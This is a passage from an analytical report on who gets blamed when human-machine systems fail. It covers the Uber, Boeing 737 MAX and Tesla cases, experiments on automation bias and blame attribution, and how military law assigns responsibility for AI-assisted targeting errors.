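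In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB reached its findings, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. That charge was still pending when Avery discussed the case in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Kroll and colleagues call her a moral crumple zone. The term fits the outcome, since only she was convicted, but she had one main task and was not doing it. The better complaint is that Uber gave a single person a job that Bainbridge had shown to be almost impossible to do well for hours, and no court examined that decision.

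Suspicion in the 737 MAX crashes first fell on the pilots. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. After the first crash, it directed airlines to an existing checklist, which implied that a competent crew could have coped. The night before the Lion Air crash, a crew with an off-duty pilot in the spare seat had survived the same fault in the same aircraft.

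The second crash made that position much harder to defend. The Ethiopian pilots knew about MCAS and had begun the checklist, yet they still lost control. Regulators worldwide grounded the fleet within days, and it stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States. In April 2019, Boeing's chief executive still suggested that crews had not completely followed the procedures. In 2021, the company accepted liability for compensating the Ethiopian victims' families. Kroll and colleagues attribute the failure to business pressure. Boeing had argued to regulators that a similar system already worked in a military tanker, but it did not explain to pilots the important differences in the MAX.

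In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the regulator, not with causing the deaths, and agreed to defer prosecution in return for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Although blame had moved from the pilots to the company, no executive stood trial. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, a technical pilot who had dealt with the regulator about training, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The government then agreed not to prosecute in exchange for further payments and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he doubted that dismissal was in the public interest, and victims' relatives asked an appeals court to reverse his decision.

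Only the Florida case produced a numerical division of fault. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned one-third of the fault to Tesla and two-thirds to McGee, who had settled separately. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against the company to about $243 million. Tesla called the verdict "wrong" and sought to have it overturned or the case retried, according to the litigation tracker AI Standard of Care.

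Elish and Hwang predicted in 2015 that the law would keep holding drivers liable whenever an automated car performed as designed. The Tempe prosecution fits that prediction, but the Florida verdict fits only partly, because the jury also held Tesla responsible for a system that required the driver's constant attention but allowed it to lapse.

### What moved blame upward

Repeated accidents did the most to shift blame away from operators. One crash can plausibly be the fault of one crew, but a second crash with a different crew and the same failure points to something the two had in common. The Therac-25 and 737 MAX accidents were repeated, while the Tempe crash was a single event. Repetition helps only if someone connects the cases, which can take time when each hospital or airline sees just one. According to Marquette University Law School, the NTSB found that in two earlier fatal Tesla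 crashes an attentive driver would have seen the truck ahead for several seconds, so each crash on its own looked like the result of an inattentive driver.

Recorded data also mattered, but it shifted blame towards whatever the recorder measured. Flight recorders showed MCAS pushing the nose down against the pilots. In Florida, an expert for the plaintiffs recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. In Tempe, the most memorable recording showed the driver's face, and no camera had filmed the meetings where Uber decided to put one person in each car. *Unreliable numbers* adds that if a badly designed program mishandles a user's correction, the log may record the result as something the user ordered.

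An independent investigator can supply the missing context, but only if the people who decide on charges get the findings in time. In Tempe, the findings came after prosecutors had cleared Uber. Investigators may also not be fully independent. The Ethiopian state owns the airline that operated flight 302, and American and French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew. The Americans represented the country that had built and certified the aircraft, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

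Victims' relatives kept some cases open long after officials might have closed them. The families of the 737 MAX victims organised, went to court to oppose the government's agreements with Boeing, and insisted that the deaths resulted from a crime. In Florida, the plaintiffs took Tesla to trial. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, so no jury in a civil trial heard how the company had set up its tests.

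These outcomes required a defendant whom victims could sue. Boeing and Tesla had money, lawyers and a legal duty to the people they might harm, and Piper lost only because someone could bring a claim against it. The law bars many comparable suits over harm done by armed forces.

Four cases are too few to say which of these conditions is necessary, and the conditions tend to occur together because a large disaster attracts investigators, families and lawyers at once. Whether the operator survived may matter just as much. The pilots of both 737s died, so prosecutors could not have charged them. The Tempe driver survived, and she is the only operator in these cases who was convicted of a crime.

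### The bias in a list of famous accidents

Who took the blame affects which accidents people remember. Writers on moral crumple zones look for cases with a visible scapegoat, which makes operator blame seem more common than it is. But accidents also become famous when someone contests the first explanation, as the families of 737 MAX crash victims did. When a truck driver accepts a fine and nobody asks about his schedule, the case is unlikely to appear in a book. This second bias makes blame seem to shift from operators to organizations more often than it does, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

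The systematic counts are also selective. Holloway and Johnson left out the NTSB's short briefs on lesser accidents and make no claims about them. The 27 Canadian reports cover seven years, yet in 2002 alone Canada's investigators were notified of 1,812 accidents and 1,374 incidents. The finding that investigators look beyond the operator therefore applies to the small fraction of events serious enough to get a long report. For the same reason, a strike that kills one family in a car will probably get a less thorough inquiry than one that destroys a school, and the record of famous accidents offers less guidance about it.

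## Experiments on human checkers and on whom observers blame

In experiments, researchers invent the cases and change one detail at a time, so the results do not depend on which accidents became famous. In some, a person checks advice from a machine, and the researchers count the errors the person misses. In others, people read about a death that a human and a machine caused together, and rate how much each is to blame. The results suggest that people often fail to correct a machine when they have little evidence of their own, and that observers blame a human monitor for such a failure almost as much as someone in full control. Neither finding holds in every case. AI labels made no detectable difference to officer cadets who could see the target for themselves, and Americans blamed drone operators less as the drones became more autonomous.

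### Wrong advice and missing alerts

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission, as Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call them in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* A person makes an error of commission by following a machine's advice despite evidence against it. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a "missile launcher" when the photograph in the file shows a water tanker. A person makes an error of omission by doing nothing because the machine raised no alert. If the software does not flag the ambulances parked outside a building, the officer may never look for them.

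Psychologists first studied both errors in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants a computer that monitored a simulated flight and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and participants who had it monitored the flight less well than those without it. They missed events that the computer failed to announce, and they followed some of its bad recommendations even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted the computer.

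The newer military experiments deal almost entirely with commission errors, because participants always receive advice and have to accept or reject it. They therefore don't cover a reviewer who sees only what the software has marked on an image.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people played the operator of an armed drone visiting 12 destinations. At each destination, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second apiece, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

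The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it did no analysis and disagreed half the time, whether or not the participant was right.

| | 135 university students, in a laboratory | 423 American adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Missile decisions reversed after the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |
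| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The last figure for the online group is worse than guessing. Random disagreement reduced accuracy this much because participants' first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them was usually wrong.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students did not defer more to a life-sized humanoid in the room than to its projection on a screen. Online participants changed their answers 68% of the time when an animated humanoid disagreed with them and 65% of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. The text box is the most similar of these to targeting software.

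Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, though many participants had a sensible reason to defer. Those who deferred had started out unsure, with an average confidence of about 50 out of 100, against about 66 for those who did not. They also tended to think the robot was intelligent. A person who has half forgotten a photograph and believes the adviser is competent should give its opinion some weight. The belief was wrong, but participants could not discover that because nobody told them which of their answers had been correct. A targeting officer may be in the same position if reports on whom a strike killed never reach the targeting cell.

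The task had little in common with real targeting, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, and none of the participants were recruited for their military expertise. The experiments also had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people defer to a machine more than they would to a colleague.

The researchers suggest making users deliberate before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Such measures reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in the researchers' own study, participants could take as long as they wanted over their first answer, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. So an armed force can't assume that officers will resist bad advice just because they recorded their own view first.

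### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. After five practice rounds with feedback, respondents judged whether each of ten partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, which is of the same order as some review times reported from Gaza. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn told them that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still going through it.

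People changed 23% of their answers after a suggestion. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it does not show that they were more independent than the drone operators. They switched most often for a well-trained human analyst, so they had no general preference for machines. When the adviser was still in training, however, they switched more often for the algorithm than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even a partly trained algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a partly trained analyst.

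Their main result is that the chance of switching to follow an algorithm's advice varied with respondents' prior knowledge and experience of AI. Holding other factors constant, it was 20% for those with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The differences are modest, and few people were at the high end of the scale. Only 25 of more than 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

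Switching alone is a poor measure of bias, because some of the advice was correct. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, those who knew little about AI corrected a mistake in only about half of the switches that affected accuracy, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the rest. For those who knew the most, nearly 70% of such switches were corrections. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped people choose which advice to follow, which is more useful to an armed force than having them follow less of it.

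Respondents who got every practice round right changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. Those who trusted AI in general also switched more often. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a study in which Sophie Nightingale's team had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-made, using guidance presented as coming from either humans or AI. Nightingale warned that people may rely on technology too much because they wrongly believe it removes bias.

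### Cadets who could see for themselves

An experiment by Dobos and colleagues gives some reason to doubt Horowitz and Kahn's view that ordinary adults are a fair substitute for soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn reasoned that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and they saw no reason for the two groups to differ. Dobos and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers, most of them in their third year at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The trainee controlled a remote gun and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger had a gun in some clips and a phone or camera in others. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

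The labels made no detectable difference. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets were confident enough in what they could see to ignore the labels, but they warn against concluding that such tools would have no effect in battle. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The labels also only named objects, whereas the robot in the drone experiments gave an assessment of whether the people below were enemies.

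The evidence available to the checker may explain why the cadets resisted bad advice and the drone operators did not. The cadets could look at the stranger's hands for the whole clip, but the drone operators had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had vanished. In a real strike, a drone crew watching live video is closer to the cadets' position, while an officer who sees only a target file assembled by the software that recommended the target is closer to the drone operators'. Unlike them, the officer can ask for more information if there is time. Experience could also explain the difference, since nobody ran both experiments on the same people.

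### When a human and a machine both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examined how much observers blame a checker who misses a fatal error. The researchers asked Americans about cars with a main driver and a monitor who could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy the driver and the monitor each were, and how far each had caused the death. The answers to the two questions were similar, so the researchers combined them.

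In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved. Participants blamed the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine. In the other version, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing. The table gives the average ratings for that version from two experiments, the first with 786 people and the second with 779. In the second experiment, the machine's rating covers both the car and the company that made it.

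| Main driver and monitor | Human, first experiment | Machine, first experiment | Human, second experiment | Machine, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | – | – | 76 | 36 |
| Human, with a machine monitoring | 78 | 53 | 73 | 49 |
| Machine, with a human monitoring | 73 | 57 | 70 | 60 |
| Machine alone, with a human passenger | – | – | 33 | 76 |
| Two humans | 74 and 74 | – | – | – |
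| Two machines | – | 68 and 69 | – | – |

Awad and colleagues concluded that people blame a machine less when it shares control with a human. They expected juries to share this bias and so put too little pressure on manufacturers.

The results only partly support Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. Observers blamed a person who shared control with a machine about as much as one who shared it with another person. The machine's blame score fell instead, by 10 to 15 points in the first experiment and by 16 to 27 in the second. But a human who only monitored the car received 70 points, almost as many as someone who drove an ordinary car alone. As Elish would expect, most of the blame stayed with the person even after control had moved to the machine.

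The row in which a machine drives and a human monitors is the closest to AI-assisted targeting, where software recommends a target and an officer fails to object. The match is imperfect because the officer has to approve the target, while the human monitor in the car does nothing.

The machine no longer received less blame than the human in a third experiment, in which 973 people read about a driver who had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. When a human and a machine shared control, ratings for both ranged from the high 30s to the low 40s if the car stayed on course and killed the five. People seem to blame the machine less when it shares a plain mistake with a human, but not when both face a choice between two bad outcomes. A strike on a misidentified school is a plain mistake, while a commander who accepts some civilian deaths to destroy an important target is choosing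 between two bad outcomes.

### Whether automation reduces the operator's blame

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (2025), Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer ran three survey experiments about drones with the American public. They varied how much the drone did by itself and measured how much people blamed the operator when a mistake killed civilians. Blame fell as the drone's autonomy rose. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service personnel, describes a similar result for cars from Zhai and colleagues. They found that people held humans less responsible at higher levels of automation, partly because they thought the humans had less control.

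This finding can be reconciled with the car experiments, which it seems to contradict. In Awad and colleagues' second experiment, the human's rating was almost the same for driving and monitoring, but fell from 70 to 33 when the human became a passenger and no longer had a duty to step in. If people judge drone operators in the same way, a fully autonomous weapon would relieve the operator of much of the blame, but a decision-support system would not, because the operator would still have a duty to step in.

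*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) is harder to reconcile with the car experiments. Across three studies, people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was human or machine. In the third study, blaming one party more also meant blaming the other less. In the car experiments, by contrast, the machine's score fell without a matching rise in the human's.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Awad and colleagues collected their data in 2017, when few people had dealt with a capable AI system, and they wondered whether people would remain lenient towards machines once such systems became familiar. The two groups also used different scenarios. Meier and colleagues limit their conclusion to machines that people see as autonomous actors, and people may see a car that only monitors a driver as more like equipment.

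In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2023) presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many held the weapon morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved. The philosopher John Danaher had warned of a "retribution gap", in which the public wants to punish someone but nobody deserves it. Blaming the weapon does not close that gap, since nobody can punish a weapon, but it suggests that the public would not automatically blame the nearest officer.

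### Following orders and holding leaders to account

Unlike these experiments, *AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, gives the operator a superior. It reports three surveys about a drone that could attack a terrorist compound. Launching the missile would endanger a child, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Some participants read about a human pilot, and others about an AI or an autonomous drone that made the decision. Most people were willing to judge the AI morally, and about half were willing to judge the drone. *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* (2021), by Malle and Scheutz, similarly summarises the wider research as showing that many people evaluate machines morally and expect them to decide as a human should.

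Participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but did not make this distinction for the machines. Malle's group attributed the difference to the chain of command. The pilot's superiors had approved the strike, so launching it had their backing and cancelling it went against them. People were less inclined to see a machine as part of that hierarchy, so the superiors' approval did less to excuse a machine that launched.

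A targeting officer who approves a strike that commanders want might therefore get some protection from public blame. An officer who refuses would be more exposed if an attack followed. That gives a checker a reason to approve in doubtful cases, apart from automation bias. The protection may not extend to a mistaken strike, because the pilot in the story knew about the child and chose deliberately, and nobody had given the commanders false information.

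If orders partly excuse the subordinate, people might blame the superior instead. James Igoe Walsh tested this in *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), a survey experiment on weapons that select and attack targets without direct human input. Respondents still held political and military leaders responsible for failed missions and civilian deaths when the weapon was autonomous. They also assigned some responsibility to the people who designed and programmed it.

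Walsh's result is the best experimental support for the view that blame moves up to commanders and the state. It is also consistent with the findings of Zwald and colleagues, since people can hold leaders fully responsible while blaming the operator less. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* cites a similar result for cars from Li and colleagues, in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash when the car was autonomous than when a human was driving.

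### How responsible the overseer feels

Observers and overseers may disagree about how much choice the overseer had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied the overseers. Their 274 participants watched ten videos from an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A support system had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, which left some participants with all six options and others with four, two or one. In the last round every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

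People who had only one option felt much less responsible than everyone else. The number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in the ratings, which is a large effect for an experiment of this type. Having two options instead of six made no significant difference. Those with one option also thought they had done less to cause the crash and had understood the situation less well. All groups blamed the developer about equally.

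Participants left with one action made better decisions in the first nine rounds than the others, so the restriction worked as a safety measure. Removing only some of the bad options produced no measurable improvement. Faas and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between performance and human choice, since performance in their experiment improved only when the human had no meaningful choice left.

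All participants could refuse every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The researchers regard refusal as a pseudo-choice because it could not get the drone out of trouble. Refusal is more meaningful in planned targeting, where not striking is usually safe for the people on the ground. But if a commander expects a certain number of targets by evening, an officer may feel that rejecting a recommendation is not really allowed.

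The delivery drone experiment is limited evidence about war because the participants had no expertise and nothing real was at stake. It also measured how responsible overseers felt, and a person can feel blameless while others hold them entirely responsible. An officer who pressed "approve" because the screen offered no other option might feel like a bystander, but the log would still record an approval.

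### Blaming people for a task they do badly

Participants in Awad and colleagues' first experiment rated each driver's competence before reading about any crash. They rated humans and machines about equally, even when the human's whole job was to monitor. This suggests that they did not share Bainbridge's view that people are poor monitors. They then blamed the human monitor heavily for missing an error.

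The checking experiments indicate that such a failure can be normal. The online drone operators changed two-thirds of their answers when random advice contradicted them, so someone who yielded to bad advice under those conditions behaved like most other people. This roughly applies the test of giving other people the same information and workload, though a fair test of a targeting officer would use trained officers. If most of them also accepted the bad recommendation, whoever designed the review would deserve more of the blame.

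Such a comparison can also count against the officer. In the Australian experiment, wrong labels did not measurably mislead cadets who had a clear view of the target. An officer who had equally good evidence and still followed the software's wrong label would have a much weaker excuse. An investigator would therefore need to know what was on the officer's screen, and for how long, before assigning blame.

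Observers might judge more leniently if they knew how often other people make the same mistake. Awad and colleagues did not test this, but it would be worth testing because a defence lawyer could present that evidence to a court, whereas newspaper readers would probably never see it.

### From a short story to a military inquiry

These experiments measured blame only for the parties listed in their questions. Awad and colleagues asked about the human in the car, the car, its maker and, in the third experiment, its programmer. Faas and colleagues asked about the overseer, the AI and its developer, and they note that the overseer's organisation might also be responsible. Neither list included a commander, so high ratings for the operator do not show that the operator would receive the most blame on a complete list. Walsh did ask about leaders, and respondents held them responsible.

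The reader of a vignette also learns at once what a real investigation has to establish, for example that both drivers made a mistake and that a pedestrian died. After an air strike, officials may dispute who saw what, keep the target file secret or take months to admit that the dead were civilians. Inquiry members may have read the file, but they also know how the strike ended, so they are as exposed to hindsight as the survey respondents.

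A respondent can also give 73 points to the human and 57 to the machine without deciding what should happen to either, whereas an inquiry has to choose whether to reprimand someone, refer the case to prosecutors or close it. A person who considers an officer fairly blameworthy might still oppose a punishment that would end the officer's career.

The respondents were mostly civilians, and many of the studies used only Americans. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, experiments on such weapons rely heavily on American respondents and often describe the targets as terrorists, which may artificially raise approval. People who approve of a strike's purpose may also be more lenient toward those who carried it out, and that leniency would probably disappear in a story about a bombed school.

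Vignettes should be a better guide to how newspaper readers and civilian juries assign blame than to how military inquiries do. The Miami jury in the Tesla case blamed the driver more than the company, which is the direction Awad and colleagues had predicted. But it still ordered Tesla to pay large damages, so it was less lenient toward the manufacturer than their prediction implied.

The members of a military inquiry know the job, have rules to apply and work for the institution they are investigating. An investigator who has reviewed targets under pressure may sympathise with an officer who trusted the software, or may think a competent officer would have caught the error. The investigator may also hesitate to criticise a general or a platform on which the whole force depends. To find out how these pressures affect blame, researchers could give serving officers a complete case file and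 ask them to recommend a penalty for each person in it, from the analyst to the commander.

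## How military law and the chain of command assign responsibility

Investigators cannot assume that deaths in an air strike mean something went wrong, as they can after an air crash, because soldiers may kill lawfully. The law of war even permits an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the deaths are not excessive relative to the military gain. A court or inquiry therefore has to establish what the attackers believed and how carefully they checked. An honest mistake rarely makes anyone a war criminal, whatever their rank, but it can expose an officer to a lesser charge for neglecting a duty. It can also oblige the state to pay compensation, though victims have almost nowhere to enforce that obligation.

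### Precautions before an attack

The main duties come from Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all their operations. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if they can expect that harm to be excessive. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

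The Protocol had 174 member states in 2023, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary on the Pentagon's law-of-war manual. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members. A rule can still bind states outside a treaty if it is customary law, meaning that states generally follow it because they consider it binding. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, considers all three countries bound by the Protocol's bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, writes that the United States also accepts the general duty of precaution as custom. The remaining disagreement is about how much the duty requires.

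"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the military and humanitarian circumstances. Troops under fire can check less than a staff planning next week's strikes. The Pentagon's manual requires decisions in good faith on the available information, while Articles of War argues that attackers must consider everything relevant that is reasonably available. The difference matters when the software shows an officer one photograph and a newer one is in another agency's database. She can honestly say that the screen showed a depot, but she could have asked for the newer photograph.

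A Sanremo roundtable paper from the IIHL (2021), an institute that teaches the law of war, places the duty to take precautions on whoever has the authority and the practical means to act. It rejects the position, declared by some states, that certain precautions apply only above a given level of command. It adds that even the soldiers carrying out an attack may have to verify the target if they can. Senior commanders also have this duty, because only they can order new images of a whole region or change how often their staffs review old files.

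AI could make it more or less feasible to verify a target before a strike. If software can compare a target file with yesterday's satellite image in seconds, a force can no longer say that the check takes too long. But Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI carries faulty intelligence into decisions faster and leaves fewer chances to verify it. In a planned campaign, commanders largely create that time pressure themselves. If a headquarters allows 40 seconds for each target, an officer may do everything feasible in that time, and responsibility for any breach then lies with whoever set the pace. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) extends the duty of verification to the accuracy and reliability of the software. Testing that is possible for the people who buy and deploy the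 system, but not for an officer in a targeting cell.

### Doubt, good faith and hindsight

Under Article 52 of the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a school, house or place of worship is in military use must presume that it is not. The Pentagon used to deny in its manual that customary law contained this presumption. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon reversed its position in the 2023 edition, and decision-makers must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An attack can still be lawful despite some doubt, and the law sets no fixed standard of proof, so a program's confidence score of 94% does not by itself determine whether an attack is lawful.

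The manual also requires commanders to honestly believe that the target is military. Courts judge that belief by what the commander knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. Judging commanders this way guards against the hindsight that Perrow complained of in accident inquiries, and it protects generals as well as operators. But Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, points out that the belief must also be reasonable. A sincere but negligent belief does not make an attack lawful, though it may reduce or remove the attacker's guilt.

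The manual treats measures against cognitive bias, such as training or asking colleagues to argue against a target, as going beyond what the law requires. Articles of War disagrees, arguing that if a force knows that bias leads people to misidentify targets and that such measures help, using them is part of taking feasible precautions. The experiments on automation bias strengthen this argument, because an armed force can hardly claim to be unaware of the problem. They also suggest that the duty is hard to meet, since most of the drone operators deferred to the robot even after committing to their own answer.

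### Orders from people and suggestions from software

A pilot in command can refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, but a soldier who disobeys a lawful order commits an offence, and American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, similarly excuses subordinates who had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, provided it was not manifestly so. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but an order to fire at coordinates listed in a target file as a rocket workshop is not, so the crew that launches the missile is usually safe from prosecution.

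The defence of superior orders is less useful to the officer who approved the target. Software has no rank, so rejecting its suggestion does not disobey an order. A superior may demand 80 approved targets by evening, but the officer still decides whether to approve each one. Her defence has to be that she believed the information in the target file.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike* that not every breach of these rules is a war crime. The Protocol lists attacking civilians "wilfully" as a grave breach, but not failing to take precautions. The Rome Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians or civilian objects, and its general rule in Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. An officer who attacks a clinic believing it is a barracks does not intend to attack a civilian object.

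In the Air France 447 case, the Paris court convicted two companies because their negligence had contributed to deaths. International criminal law, by contrast, has no equivalent offence of negligently killing civilians in an attack, and it tries individuals, not companies or armed forces.

Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, is enough for a war crime. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) found that several international courts had accepted recklessness, though not consistently. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, argues that it can be enough, but acknowledges that the American military generally reads "wilfully" as "deliberately". Just Security doubts that even gross negligence would support a conviction under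 the Rome Statute. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* takes a middle position, arguing that a failure to verify a target is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure can be evidence that the attacker knew of the danger or was reckless about it.

Even on the wider view, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused saw the risk. Automation bias makes this harder, because a person who trusts the machine completely sees no risk. A commander who has read the research, or a report of the software's errors, has a weaker defence, because he may have a good idea of how often his staff will approve the wrong building even if he knows nothing about the particular one they hit.

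### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. The modern doctrine began with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who led Japanese forces in the Philippines while they massacred civilians and prisoners. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, and he was hanged in February 1946. Two justices dissented, objecting that nobody had charged him with ordering the atrocities or even knowing of them.

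Later law defined the doctrine more tightly. To convict a military commander under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a court must find that:

- the commander had effective control over the forces concerned;
- those forces committed a crime that the court can try;
- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to do so;
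- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or report it for prosecution.

Article 28 holds military commanders to a "should have known" standard and sets a stricter test of knowledge for civilian superiors. Under the military standard, a general who never asked how well the software worked is liable only if there was reason to know of a crime, and an honest targeting error usually isn't one. The software cannot commit the crime either, because a program cannot have a guilty mind. A commander who personally approved the strike is answerable for that decision, but the prosecutor must then prove the commander's own intent.

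The Protocol provides broader grounds for discipline. Its Article 86 mentions disciplinary as well as criminal responsibility for superiors who failed to stop a subordinate's "breach", a term that includes violations short of a war crime. A general who knew that officers were skipping checks and let them continue could be penalised on that basis. A service can also relieve a commander of duty without proving any offence. Filler explains this practice as removing leaders who fail to build organisations that behave responsibly without constant supervision. Both measures depend on a more senior officer or official choosing to act.

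### An officer approves the wrong building

In an invented case under American law, targeting software identifies a building as a rocket workshop because metal tubes lie in its yard. The tubes are irrigation pipes, and the missile kills 14 factory workers. A unit rule required the targeting officer to open the latest photograph, but she approved the target without doing so. The photograph showed a line of tractors. The colonel who signed the list had demanded 80 targets a day. A general had deployed the software after reading in a test report that it confused pipes with rockets.

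| Person | Could a court find a war crime? | More realistic consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian analyst who passed on the match | No, because he believed it | A reprimand or dismissal |
| Targeting officer | Not on these facts, since she never saw the tractors | A charge of dereliction of duty, or a reprimand |
| Staff lawyer who cleared the file | No, because the file looked lawful | Dereliction, if a rule required a check that the lawyer skipped |
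| Missile crew | No, because the order was not manifestly unlawful | Probably none |
| Colonel | Not for an honest approval; not through subordinates who committed no crime | Loss of command, or discipline for tolerating skipped checks |
| General | Perhaps, if recklessness is enough and the risk was serious | Loss of command, or a finding of poor judgement |
| Software supplier | Very unlikely | A lawsuit, if the contractor defences fail |
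| The state | States do not stand trial for crimes | A duty to compensate, with no easy way to enforce it |

The outcome depends on what the targeting officer knew. If she had seen the tractors, suspected a farm supplier and approved the strike anyway, she might be a war criminal under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but not under the American reading of "wilfully". If she had known it was a factory with no military use, she could face a murder charge in a military court. American military law has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors use ordinary offences. Kumar quotes a retired military lawyer who considers murder and manslaughter a very poor fit for targeting decisions.

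Dereliction of duty is a better-fitting charge, and Just Security recommends prosecuting it under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it, but they do not have to prove intent to hit civilians. Article 92 generally does not cover civilian analysts or a supplier's engineers.

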